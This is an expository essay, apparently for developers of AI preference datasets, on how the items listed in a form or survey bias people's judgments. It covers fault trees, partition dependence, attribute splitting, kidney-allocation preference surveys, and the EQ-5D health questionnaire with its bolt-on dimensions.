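### Removing branches from a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to organise the ways something can fail. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when parts of one are missing. The study was about people's beliefs on an everyday factual question, why cars fail to start.

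In an experiment reported in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), college students estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips were due to each cause on a list. One group saw six causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the six plus "all other problems". The instructions warned everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover all possibilities. The paper also gives results for a group of professional mechanics. The third column below shows what "all other problems" should have received if people had moved the missing causes there.

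| Who answered, and which causes were missing | "All other problems", full tree | Expected after removal | Actual after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

In the first row, the three missing causes had accounted for 39.0% of failures in the full tree. Adding the 7.8% originally assigned to "other" gives 46.8%, but students put only 14.0% in that category. They assigned most of the missing failures to the causes still listed. The battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, and the fuel system's from 19.3% to 30.9%.

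Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, almost as insensitive as the students. That seems slightly harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same shortened tree. But the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people, so the difference may not mean much.

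A second experiment replicated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. If the same holds for judgments of harm, which would need a separate test, an annotator with a short list of dangers might miss the unlisted ones and also rate the whole text as safer.

The researchers' explanation was that people didn't think of causes they weren't shown. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two alternatives. People might be unsure which problems belong under which heading, or they might trust the diagram to show the main causes. Those who trust the diagram are treating the list as evidence, so their answers aren't entirely foolish. Respondents could reason the same way about values. Someone who sees gender on a form about whom to save may assume that its writers had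 a reason to think gender matters.

Under all three explanations, dataset designers can't conclude from a small number of "other" answers that the list is complete.

### Starting from equal shares

Suppose someone who knows nothing about next week's weather has to estimate the chance that Sunday will be hotter than any other day that week. They may see two possibilities, that it will or it won't, and start near one half. But if they are asked about the same event in different words, whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, they may think of seven days and start near one seventh.

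Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call this partition dependence, because the estimate depends on how somebody has divided up the possibilities. They suggest that people begin by giving every listed possibility an equal share, then adjust towards what they believe, but not far enough. A simple way to write this is

$$\text{estimate}_i = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1 - \lambda)\, b_i$$

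Here n is the number of listed possibilities, b is the answer the person would give if the list had no influence, and λ is how strongly they stick to equal shares. The list has no effect when λ = 0 and determines the answer when λ = 1.

Five studies supported the account, for both separate events and continuous quantities. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, which is a point in favour of lists when respondents are well informed. But even top experts in decision analysis, whose job includes eliciting probabilities from other people, were susceptible.

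Equal shares can't be the whole explanation of the car experiment. The shortened trees had four categories, so a person who started with equal shares would give "all other problems" 25% and then adjust upwards, towards 46.8% or 61.1%. All three groups in the table ended below 25%. Something else must have lowered the figure, perhaps trust in the diagram or the difficulty of thinking of unnamed causes. Conversely, Fox and Clemen argue that the older explanations can't fully account for partition dependence. The two effects probably overlap, and both reduce the share people give to whatever the list leaves unnamed.

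Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four earlier experiments of this kind with 603 Americans. They mostly found the effect again when people estimated probabilities, but it was weaker than in the original studies. They found no consistent support for it in the one experiment where people chose between options instead of estimating.

That last result is a reason for caution about values, because choices are closer to values than estimates are. The wider evidence on choices is mixed. Ding and Feldman describe an experiment in which people picked candies from three bowls containing four types in total, and tended to spread their choices across both bowls and types. One later team failed to reproduce this result, and another succeeded.

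### Splitting one attribute into two

In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic policy or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", which 52% chose, while 33% chose domestic policy. The war on terrorism was only one part of foreign policy, yet it attracted more support than foreign policy as a whole. The question asked about priorities, so the result concerns values. However, the more specific label also reminded respondents of the September 11 attacks a few months earlier.

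Decision analysts have studied a more controlled version of this by asking people to divide points among attributes such as cost and environmental damage, then using the points as weights when comparing plans. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) examined how describing an objective in more detail affects the weights. When an attribute is split in two, the parts together usually get more weight than the undivided attribute did. The 1978 fault-tree paper had found the same effect for beliefs, as people judged a cause more important when the tree showed it as two branches.

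This effect would arise if people started from equal weights and adjusted too little toward their own view. Suppose a person thinks health should get 40% of the weight and two other attributes 30% each, but moves only halfway from equal weights to that view. With three attributes on the list, health gets about 37%. If the list splits health into two equally important parts, each part gets 22.5%, and health's total rises to 45%. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) use this explanation to estimate the bias and correct for it in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*.

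Marttunen, Belton and Lienert reviewed the experiments on splitting in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (2018) and found that all of them reported a difference between split and unsplit weights. Warning people about this bias didn't reliably prevent it. In one experiment on the regulation of a lake and river, most university students avoided the bias, but nearly all the local residents showed it. The residents presumably knew the lake better than the students, so knowledge of the subject may protect people less against this bias than it does when they estimate probabilities.

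The review also looked at 61 real decisions about energy and the environment, where the structure of the list again seemed to influence the weights. But Marttunen and colleagues found no evidence that people tend to weight everything equally. They point to research on personally important decisions, such as choosing a house, in which people weight a few objectives heavily and give the rest little attention. This counts against the idea that people generally value everything equally.

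*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* offers a different explanation, that people's answers mostly reflect the order in which they rank the attributes, and much less how strongly they prefer one to another. It adds that splitting an attribute can lower its weight as well as raise it. For example, suppose someone who always answers sincerely ranks three attributes and gives them 3, 2 and 1 points, so the top attribute has half the total. If that attribute is split in two and both parts still rank above everything else, the points are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the two parts together have 70%. If each part alone seems less important than the other attributes, the parts come last and together have only 30%.

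Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that researchers had drawn conclusions about individuals from the average weights of large groups, which tend towards equality anyway. If half of a group gives cost a weight of 80% and the other half gives it 20%, the average is 50%, although nobody chose 50%. This is a fair criticism of the psychology, but it is less reassuring for a developer who trains a model on many annotators' pooled answers.

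Splitting affects people's choices even when money is at stake. In *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk* (Guhling and Römeis, 2026), people chose between gambles in an online experiment with real payments. Splitting one event into two made people about 19.5 percentage points more likely to choose the gamble that did better in that event. Further splits added less. So a form that lists five kinds of harm and has a single entry for helpfulness may lead people to give harm more weight, though most of the increase could come from the first split.

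### Tick-all lists and yes-or-no questions

Survey designers choose how people respond to items as well as which items to include. *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Lau and Kennedy, 2019) compared two common response formats in a Pew survey of 4,581 US adults. Half saw lists of unpleasant experiences and ticked all that had happened to them or their families. The other half answered yes or no for each experience. Lau and Kennedy call the second format "forced-choice", but respondents could say no to everything.

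These were questions of fact. A larger share of people reported each of the 12 items in the yes-or-no format than in the tick-all list, by 8 percentage points on average. For example, 52% said in the yes-or-no format that a mechanic or home repairman had overcharged them, compared with 36% in the list. The items ranked in almost the same order in both formats, so a researcher who wanted only a ranking could have used either.

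Lau and Kennedy argue that the higher figures are more accurate. They didn't check anyone's records, but people have little reason to invent a bankruptcy or an addiction, and someone skimming a long list may easily fail to tick one. Pew now uses yes-or-no questions in its online surveys whenever it can. OpenAI's form for InstructGPT had a separate yes-or-no entry for each problem, which at least made annotators consider each one.

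The argument is weaker for values. In an earlier Pew experiment with 4,867 adults, 44% ticked "honor and duty are my core values" as describing them well, but 78% said yes when asked about each trait separately. The statement moved from fourth place to second. Lau and Kennedy don't know exactly why the 34-point gap was so large, but they note that answers about vague attitudes are generally more sensitive to format than answers about concrete events.

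Researchers have no independent record to show whether honor and duty are a person's core values. Kalton and Schuman explain that researchers can, in principle, check answers to factual questions against another source, but for opinions they mostly have to compare one version of a question with another. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, make the same distinction between estimates, which researchers can compare with the truth, and valuations, which they can check only for consistency. In their experiment, 336 people traded off features of apartments, and the resulting weights depended on which feature the researchers used as the reference point.

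A consistency check can still expose errors. In Pew's tick-all list of traits, 57% of people ticked whichever trait came first and 42% ticked whichever came last, even though the order varied from person to person. The yes-or-no format showed no such effect, but people tend to say yes to statements about attitudes. Kalton and Schuman report an experiment in which 59.6% agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions. When the statement was reversed, 43.2% disagreed, although the two figures should have matched. The tick-all format may therefore have undercounted people who value honor and duty, and the yes-or-no format may have overcounted them.

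## Choosing the attributes for kidney allocation

If the items on a list can change people's answers this much, one remedy is to let the public write the list. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney.

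Sometimes several sets of swaps would help the same number of patients, and which set the standard algorithm selects depends on details of the software. Freedman and colleagues wanted to use the public's moral views to break those ties.

### How eight attributes became three

Researchers asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four things about a patient that an allocation policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories. They discarded anything the American system already used, such as medical compatibility, and any category that more people wanted excluded than included, which left eight categories.

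| Category | Should count | Should not count | Kept for the next survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 | Yes |
| Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 | Yes |
| General health | 44 | 9 | Yes |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 | No |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 | No |
| Expected future, including life expectancy | 8 | 1 | No |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 | No |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 | No |

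The researchers cut the list after the third row because mentions fell steeply, from 44 to 18. But the number of people who think of an attribute can differ greatly from the number who would accept it. Nobody objected to "attitude", which meant a patient's mental readiness for surgery, yet it came last. Freedman and colleagues say that perhaps 30 people would have accepted criminal record if the survey had asked about it directly. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (Freedman, 2017), the undergraduate thesis behind the study, shows that the survey gave age as an example answer in both questions. The researchers concede that this probably raised the count for age.

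They then gave each attribute two values. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. Freedman chose 30 instead of 20 so that the young heavy drinkers wouldn't also be breaking the law.

### What 289 people chose

Three attributes with two values each make eight possible patients and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people chose one patient from every pair, which gave 8,092 choices. They had to choose, so they could not record hesitation, which *Who Gets the Kidney?* describes as pervasive in research on kidney dilemmas.

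The researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model in a form where a patient with twice another's score should be chosen over the other two times out of three. They set the top score to 1.

| Patient | Share of choices won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
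| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.7% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Freedman's thesis also gives the counts for each pair, which are more informative than the scores. They show that near-unanimity about one attribute on its own isn't a measure of how much it matters. When two healthy 30-year-olds differed only in drinking, 96% of people chose the light drinker, and when two healthy light drinkers differed only in age, 92% chose the younger one. But when the two attributes conflicted, 180 people chose the young heavy drinker and only 109 the old light drinker, even though agreement had been slightly higher on drinking than on age. Bigman and Gray's forced question about gender also couldn't show how much gender mattered to people.

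### Breaking the ties

The adapted algorithm runs twice. The first run ignores the scores and finds the largest number of patients that any set of swaps can help. The second run considers only the sets that help that many, and picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. The algorithm therefore never helps one high-scoring patient instead of two others. Freedman and colleagues restricted the scores this way because survey participants had never been asked about groups of different sizes.

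The researchers simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with each algorithm. Both algorithms matched about 61.7% of patients overall. The standard one matched every type of patient at about that rate, but the adapted one matched the top-ranked type nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked type, even though it used the ranking only to break ties. The ranking mainly affected pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, such as those with a type O patient. The other pairs usually found a match under either algorithm.

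In another simulation, the researchers kept the order of the eight patients but replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, from 1 down to 0.993. The results barely changed because they depended almost entirely on the order, as with the voting system for self-driving cars.

This makes the choice of values more important than it looks. If the survey had described the older patient as 50, or the heavy drinker as having two drinks a day, the middle of the ranking might well have been different. Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and don't recommend using its weights. They say a real exchange would need more than two values per attribute, and input from patients, donors and surgeons.

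### Thresholds, interactions and reasons

Offering more values for each attribute would solve only part of the problem. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about which attributes should count and had them explain three choices between patients. Ten used thresholds or other weights that didn't rise steadily with an attribute's value. Two would count age against patients only if they were much older than the others. Some counted time on the waiting list only from about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average. A survey that offers only the ages 30 and 70 can't distinguish someone whose concern grows with every year of age from someone who sees no difference until 65.

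A yes-or-no attribute is sometimes the right choice. Three interviewees cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, so a model that gave patients higher priority for each additional dependent would misrepresent these interviewees' preferences.

Attributes can also interact, so that the importance of one depends on another. Two interviewees thought children should count only if they were young, or if the patient was young, which suggested that the children were too. Freedman's survey could have detected interactions among its three attributes, but the counts show little sign of them. Participants chose the young heavy drinker over the old light drinker by 180 to 109 when both were otherwise healthy, and by 183 to 106 when both had cancer. Because these are totals, opposite interactions in different participants could cancel out. The survey couldn't have detected the interaction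 between age and children, because the researchers had already dropped dependents.

The most serious loss is information about why people think an attribute matters. Some interviewees counted heavy drinking against patients because it might damage the new kidney. Others thought patients should be held responsible for their past drinking. Both groups would choose the light drinker in Freedman's survey, but they might disagree about a patient who had stopped drinking and now had the same prognosis as anyone else. The survey described drinking only before diagnosis, so this disagreement couldn't appear in the data.

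Age raises a similar problem. Eight interviewees used it as a stand-in for how many years a transplant would add. If people in the earlier survey did the same, their answers about age partly reflected "expected future", an attribute the researchers had dropped. An algorithm that learned from those answers to favour youth would choose a 30-year-old with a poor prognosis over an older patient with more years to gain, which these people wouldn't want.

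The interviews are enough to show that identical choices can come from different values. But twenty interviews can't show how common each way of reasoning is, and people may make their reasoning sound more orderly when they explain a choice to a researcher.

Two later papers try to recover some of the missing information. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) presents a method that learns the rules people apply to individual attributes, and it predicts kidney allocation choices about as well as other methods or better. These rules can capture thresholds, but a rule about drinking still doesn't show whether the person was thinking of blame or prognosis.

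*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) argues that asking people to compare patients confuses means with ends. It instead asks them what they want the whole allocation system to achieve, and an optimisation procedure then works out which policy would achieve it. Someone who cared about a patient's drinking only because it affects prognosis could ask for more years of life without mentioning drinking. Someone who cared whether patients were to blame for their illness would be harder to accommodate, unless the designer had included desert among the outcomes. The designer still has to decide which outcomes to list, and that list is also a category scheme.

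### Asking the same people again

All of this assumes that people would make the same choices on another day. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption in two studies, with up to ten sessions of 60 kidney allocation choices over two weeks. Six of the choices were repeated in every session, with the patients and attributes in a different order. The larger study analysed responses from 52 people and described patients by years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity.

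For each repeated choice, the researchers measured how often a person gave their own most common answer. The average was above 99% on three easy choices, where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% on three contested ones, where people departed from their usual answer about one time in eight. For comparison, someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would average about 59%. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six choices.

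The best predictor of when a person would depart from their usual choice was how close the two patients' scores were in a model of that person's choices. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the departures on its own, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five attributes, as did the contested ones. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the explanation either, because people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On one contested pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual ones.

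That fits two of the accounts of what an answer is. People may construct a new preference for each hard case, or they may have stable values that rank the two patients almost equally, so that a small lapse or a change of mood changes the choice. The near-perfect consistency on easy pairs counts against the idea that people have no attitudes here.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. On average, the models from two of a person's sessions predicted the same choice for 83% of all possible pairs of patients. Even for an artificial respondent who followed fixed rules, the figure was only 89%. Most of the disagreement therefore probably came from fitting a model to 60 answers, and only a modest part from people changing how they decide.

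In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with eight attributes and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. When a choice was repeated, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Models trained on the data had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable, depending on the type of model. For the least stable group, errors also tended to increase with time after training.

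Some people relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have been working out what mattered to them. Their early answers are the better guide if they were tired, and their later ones if they were working out their views. Keswani and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell which it was from the choices alone, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

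Instability matters less for Freedman's tie-breaker than for a system that models one person, because random changes tend to cancel out across hundreds of people. Half of her participants saw each pair of patients in reverse order, and both halves produced the same ranking of the eight. But averaging wouldn't help if people changed in the same direction. If everyone stops considering the less prominent attributes when tired, a longer survey will make those attributes look less important to the public than they are.

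### Leaving race out on purpose

Race was not among the eight categories in the open survey, because most participants didn't consider it acceptable. Almost all of the 20 interviewees also ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation without prompting. The public's view matched the ethical rule in this case, but the study chose categories by counting how many participants accepted them, so a different hundred people could have led it to include race.

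Freedman argues that popular vote doesn't determine morality. Many people show an implicit racial bias in everyday decisions, and it would be wrong for an algorithm to learn it. The thesis therefore gives policymakers a role in excluding characteristics prone to such biases. On this view, excluding race is a moral decision made before the survey, and no survey result could overturn it. The same argument could apply to wealth, and it also explains why Bigman and Gray's imagined question about race seems clearly illegitimate.

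But an attribute may still influence the outcome after the designer removes it. Freedman and colleagues concede that leaving out race may allow "more subtle and hidden forms of bias". Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed described how this could happen. Three objected to using criminal records because of existing systemic biases, and one urged caution about obesity because it can reflect a person's social and economic circumstances.

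A respondent who reads that a patient has a criminal record may picture someone of a particular race or class and respond to that picture. The survey would then record the bias as a view about crime. Even if respondents have no such bias, a rule that penalises criminal records still sends fewer kidneys to groups with higher conviction rates. If the dataset contains no information about race, nobody can detect either effect. Freedman's survey at least partly blocked one such inference by telling people that both patients came from the same neighbourhood.

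These positions are more compatible than they seem, because a developer can exclude race from the decision and still measure its influence. Freedman suggests a similar approach for criminal record, which could be worth studying even if the final weights ignore it. Race needs more care, because listing it or forcing a choice could produce a racial preference among people who reject one. A separate split-form test with an "equal treatment" answer would reduce both risks, as long as its results never fed into the weights.

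Developers can also check who receives the kidneys, without asking respondents about race. The published simulations report results by patient profile and blood type but not by race or income, so they can't show whether the three chosen attributes would have favoured any racial or income group.

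## Valuing health with five fixed dimensions

Freedman and colleagues chose attributes for one decision about one organ. A national health service has to compare kidney treatments with hearing aids, cancer drugs and antidepressants, so it needs one way of describing health that works for all of them. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which helps decide what England's National Health Service pays for, prefers to measure adults' health with a questionnaire called EQ-5D. Researchers have tested what happens when they add a dimension to it, so we know more about the effects of its omissions than about those of most other category schemes.

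EQ-5D asks people to rate their problems in five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version, from 1990, had three levels for each dimension. A newer version, from 2009, has five, from no problems to extreme problems, so it can describe 5^5 = 3,125 states of health. Researchers write each state as five digits, one for each dimension. In the three-level version, 11121 means moderate pain or discomfort and no problems in the other four dimensions.

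### From five answers to a funding decision

A patient's answers only describe their health. To value a health state, researchers ask members of the public how good or bad it is, usually through time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to imagine living in the state for 10 years and then dying, and to compare that with a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the person finds the two equally good. If they judge 7 years in full health to be as good as 10 years in the state, the state's value is 7/10 = 0.7. Full health has a value of 1 and being dead has a value of 0. People can also judge a state to be worse than being dead, which gives it a negative value.

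For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, published in 2026, researchers interviewed 1,200 adults, who each valued ten of the 3,125 states this way. The interviews covered 102 states in total, and a statistical model supplied values for the rest, down to −0.567 for the worst. Much like a reward model, it learns from judgments of a few examples and then scores everything else the scheme can describe.

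A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) weights time by the value of the health state, so a year at 0.7 counts as 0.7 QALYs. Suppose a treatment raises a patient's health from 0.7 to 0.9 for ten years. The gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2 QALYs. If the treatment costs £50,000 more than the existing one, each extra QALY costs £25,000. NICE (2026) compares that figure with a threshold, which rose in April to between £25,000 and £35,000.

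Now suppose a patient has severe hearing loss and a sore knee. She walks, washes and works without difficulty and isn't anxious, so her state is 11121. A treatment costing £18,000 restores her hearing for ten years. Her knee still hurts, so her state is still 11121. The measured benefit is 0 QALYs, so the treatment would look like bad value at any price.

In practice, some people with hearing loss would report problems with their usual activities or anxiety, and a treatment that relieved those problems would show some benefit. But EQ-5D still misses some people with hearing or vision problems. Mao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Development, use and psychometric properties of vision and hearing bolt-ons*, reviewed studies that added a question about hearing or vision. The share of people reporting no problems at all fell by between 1.65% and 18.8% with a hearing question, and by between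 4.3% and 38.1% with a vision question.

### Adding a sixth dimension

Researchers call an added dimension a bolt-on. Yang, Rowen and colleagues (2015), in *An Exploratory Study to Test the Impact on Three “Bolt-On” Items*, tested hearing, vision and tiredness. They randomly assigned 300 people in South Yorkshire to four groups of 75. One group valued states described by the original five dimensions. Each of the other groups valued three of the same states with one bolt-on, set in turn to no problems, moderate problems and severe problems. The table gives the average values when the bolt-on was set to no problems and to severe problems.

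| State on the original five dimensions | No bolt-on | Hearing: none / severe | Vision: none / severe | Tiredness: none / severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (11121) | 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.69 | 0.94 / 0.82 |
| Moderate (22222) | 0.71 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.79 / 0.72 |
| Severe (22233) | 0.41 | 0.40 / 0.36 | 0.41 / 0.32 | 0.45 / 0.34 |

The first row shows the patient with the sore knee. Once the form includes hearing, her treatment raises the value of her health from 0.85 to 0.94, which is worth 0.9 QALYs over ten years (ignoring the discount that NICE applies to future benefits). At £18,000, the treatment costs £20,000 per QALY, well below the threshold. A small survey in one county couldn't decide a real case, but adding one line to the form is enough to turn a treatment with no measurable benefit into good value for money.

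The table also shows why NICE couldn't subtract a fixed amount for poor hearing or sight. Severe vision problems, compared with none, lower the value by 0.25 in the mild state, 0.15 in the moderate state and 0.09 in the severe state. Yang, Rowen and colleagues concluded that a model that adds up separate penalties is probably inadequate.

For the moderate state, telling people that someone had no hearing problems raised the value from 0.71 to 0.80, but telling them that the person had severe hearing problems left it almost unchanged, at 0.70. Perhaps people who read nothing about hearing assumed that someone with problems in every other area would also hear badly. The statistical evidence for the increase is weak. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and the researchers made 27 comparisons, so they should have expected about one false positive. However, an earlier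 experiment on sleep had found a similar increase.

### Whether the original weights moved

*Effect of adding a sleep dimension to the EQ-5D descriptive system* (Yang, Brazier and Tsuchiya, 2014) reports that experiment. Eighty people valued states described on the original five dimensions, and another 80 valued states that also described sleep. One state combined extreme pain and extreme anxiety with moderate problems in usual activities. Its average value was 0.18 when the description left out sleep and 0.49 when it said that the person had no sleep problems. The researchers suggest that people may have pictured bad sleep as part of the original state, or may have seen sound sleep as a relief from the pain.

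The researchers wanted to know whether sleep affected the values, and whether adding it changed the importance of the other five dimensions. They fitted a model to each group's answers, giving every level of every dimension a weight, the amount it takes off the value of full health. Adding sleep hardly changed most weights. For extreme mobility problems, the weight was 0.315 without the sleep dimension and 0.307 with it. The exception was self-care, where the weight for extreme problems rose from 0.122 to 0.259.

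The self-care result is hard to interpret. The researchers compared ten weights using a lenient test, which gives a false alarm one time in ten, and only the two self-care weights differed significantly. With 80 people in each group, the study could also have missed real changes in the other dimensions. Even extreme sleep problems had no significant effect on the values. The researchers hadn't expected this, because other research had found that sleep is strongly related to well-being. One of their explanations is that people already allow for poor sleep when they read about anxiety or trouble with usual activities. They concluded that adding sleep to EQ-5D seemed to have no benefit.

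More recent experiments have found clearer effects. In *Valuation of Multidimensional Health States With a Bolt-On* (2024), one group of university students valued states with and without self-care, which is one of the original five dimensions, and another group valued states with and without vision. The extra dimension lowered the average values in both groups. This is partly expected, because a description that lists another problem describes a worse state. But the self-care result also illustrates that the standard values depend on which five dimensions the designers chose. If they had left out self-care in 1990, the values of the other states would probably be higher today.

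The same study introduced a cheaper way to value bolt-ons, which its researchers call the scaling factor model. Instead of estimating every weight again, it multiplies all the old ones by a single number s and then subtracts a penalty b for the new dimension:

$$\text{value} = 1 - s\,(w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4 + w_5) - b$$

Here w₁ to w₅ are the published weights for the person's level on each of the original dimensions. If s is below 1, adding the new dimension reduces all five weights by the same proportion, so their relative importance stays the same. For example, if extreme pain lowered the health value twice as much as extreme mobility problems before, it still does.

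In 2025, Yang and Luo tried this in *Using Scaling Factor Model to Estimate the Value Set*, with two bolt-ons for psoriasis, a skin disease. They interviewed 401 people in five Chinese cities. The worst level of itchiness lowered the value of a state by 0.222, and the worst level of the confidence dimension lowered it by 0.100. With the latest Chinese weights, the scaling factor model's predictions were off by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.061 for a conventional model. But adding the two dimensions also changed the order of importance of the original five. The model multiplies all five by the same number, which can't change their order, so one of its assumptions was apparently wrong even though its predictions were more accurate.

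In *Exploring Perceived Interactions between EQ-5D-5L and Bolt-ons Using Composite Time-Tradeoff Valuations* (2026), 60 Indonesian adults valued health states and explained their reasoning. Half started with the original five dimensions and saw two more added, one at a time. A 63-year-old man said pain had mattered most to him until he saw problems with thinking, which he believed would be harder to manage. But most changes in this half came from people noticing that dimensions overlapped, for instance that itching is a kind of discomfort. The other half started with seven dimensions and saw two removed. Several of them still took the missing dimension into account, guessing how bad it was from the remaining ones.

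The man's answer fits Slovic's account of constructed preferences. People who guess at a missing dimension may have a stable view of how much it matters. Their answers change because the form gives them less information about the person they are judging. A designer could fix that by stating what respondents should assume about anything the form leaves out.

### Why NICE keeps the list short

The main argument against adding hearing to the questionnaire is that values would be harder to compare. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) gives consistency across evaluations as the reason for preferring a single questionnaire. In the 2015 experiment, the moderate state was valued at 0.71 on the standard form and 0.80 on a form that also reported good hearing. If one company used the first form and another used the second, the same patient could have two different values before either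 treatment began.

A short form is also easier to answer and to value. Respondents in a time trade-off interview have to keep the whole description in mind while they decide how many years of life to give up. Yang, Brazier and Tsuchiya note that people can handle only a limited amount of information in this task, and that the widely used questionnaires of this type have five to eight dimensions.

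A fixed list also prevents companies from choosing the dimensions that suit their product. The maker of a hearing treatment that causes insomnia, for example, would want a form with a hearing question and no sleep question. Without a fixed list, a company could also test several wordings of a question and submit the one that showed the largest benefit. Mao and colleagues found 20 wordings of a hearing bolt-on for the five-level EQ-5D, 13 of them from a single development study. *Development and Use of Cognition Bolt-Ons for the EQ-5D-3L and EQ-5D-5L*, a systematic review, counted 52 for memory and thinking.

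Critics of the short list reply that leaving out hearing isn't neutral either, since it favours treatments whose benefits fall within the five dimensions. Some prefer condition-specific measures, which describe the effects of one disease in detail. These capture more of the effects of treating that disease, but they can miss side effects and the patient's other illnesses. They may also exaggerate the disease's importance, because people who read only about bladder problems, for example, tend to give them more weight than they would when considering their health as a whole.

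Broader general measures, such as the Health Utilities Index and the 15D questionnaire, avoid some of these problems because they include vision and hearing and use the same questions for every disease. They seem to me the stronger alternative in principle, but a longer list of dimensions is harder to value and will still leave something out. NICE compromises by keeping EQ-5D as the default and accepting other measures when there is evidence that EQ-5D isn't appropriate, which puts the burden of proof on people whose problems its five dimensions miss.

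It is also unclear how much most bolt-ons would add. *Comparing Psychometric Properties of 6 of the 5-Level and 3-Level EQ-5D Bolt-Ons*, a 2026 study of a large multinational sample of the general population, tested whether bolt-ons helped distinguish groups whose health was already known to differ. Only the breathing question made a significant difference. But few people in the general population have severe problems with any one sense, so the result is weaker evidence about patients in an eye or hearing clinic.

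### Testing a change before adopting it

EQ-5D's developers have long tested dimensions before deciding whether to include them. They dropped energy, a sixth dimension in an early version, after finding that it had no significant effect on the values. More recently, researchers have tested sleep, hearing and vision. They have also examined the existing labels, including whether to split "pain or discomfort" and "anxiety or depression" into their parts. Pham, Craig and Rencz (2025) studied this split with American data in *The psychometric performance of the EQ-5D-5L composite and component items*. *Comparative performance of EQ-5D-5L bolt-ons in China and the Netherlands* describes an experimental "toolbox" of bolt-on dimensions meant for use alongside the standard form in well-defined circumstances.

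NICE took similar care over its recent move from the three-level values to the five-level ones. The older values came from interviews in the early 1990s. Before deciding, it had researchers recalculate 39 past funding decisions with the new values. The cost per QALY of cancer medicines fell by a median of 12%. For medicines for other conditions that improved quality of life without extending it, the cost per QALY rose by a median of 59%, though that figure comes from only 11 results.

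Suppose the value of living with an illness rises from 0.6 to 0.75. A drug that gives patients an extra year with the illness then gains 0.75 QALYs instead of 0.6, while one that cures the illness for a year gains 0.25 instead of 0.4. The recalculation can't separate the effect of having five answer levels from the effects of changes in the public's views and the interview methods since the 1990s. The bolt-on experiments are more informative here because they change one thing at a time.

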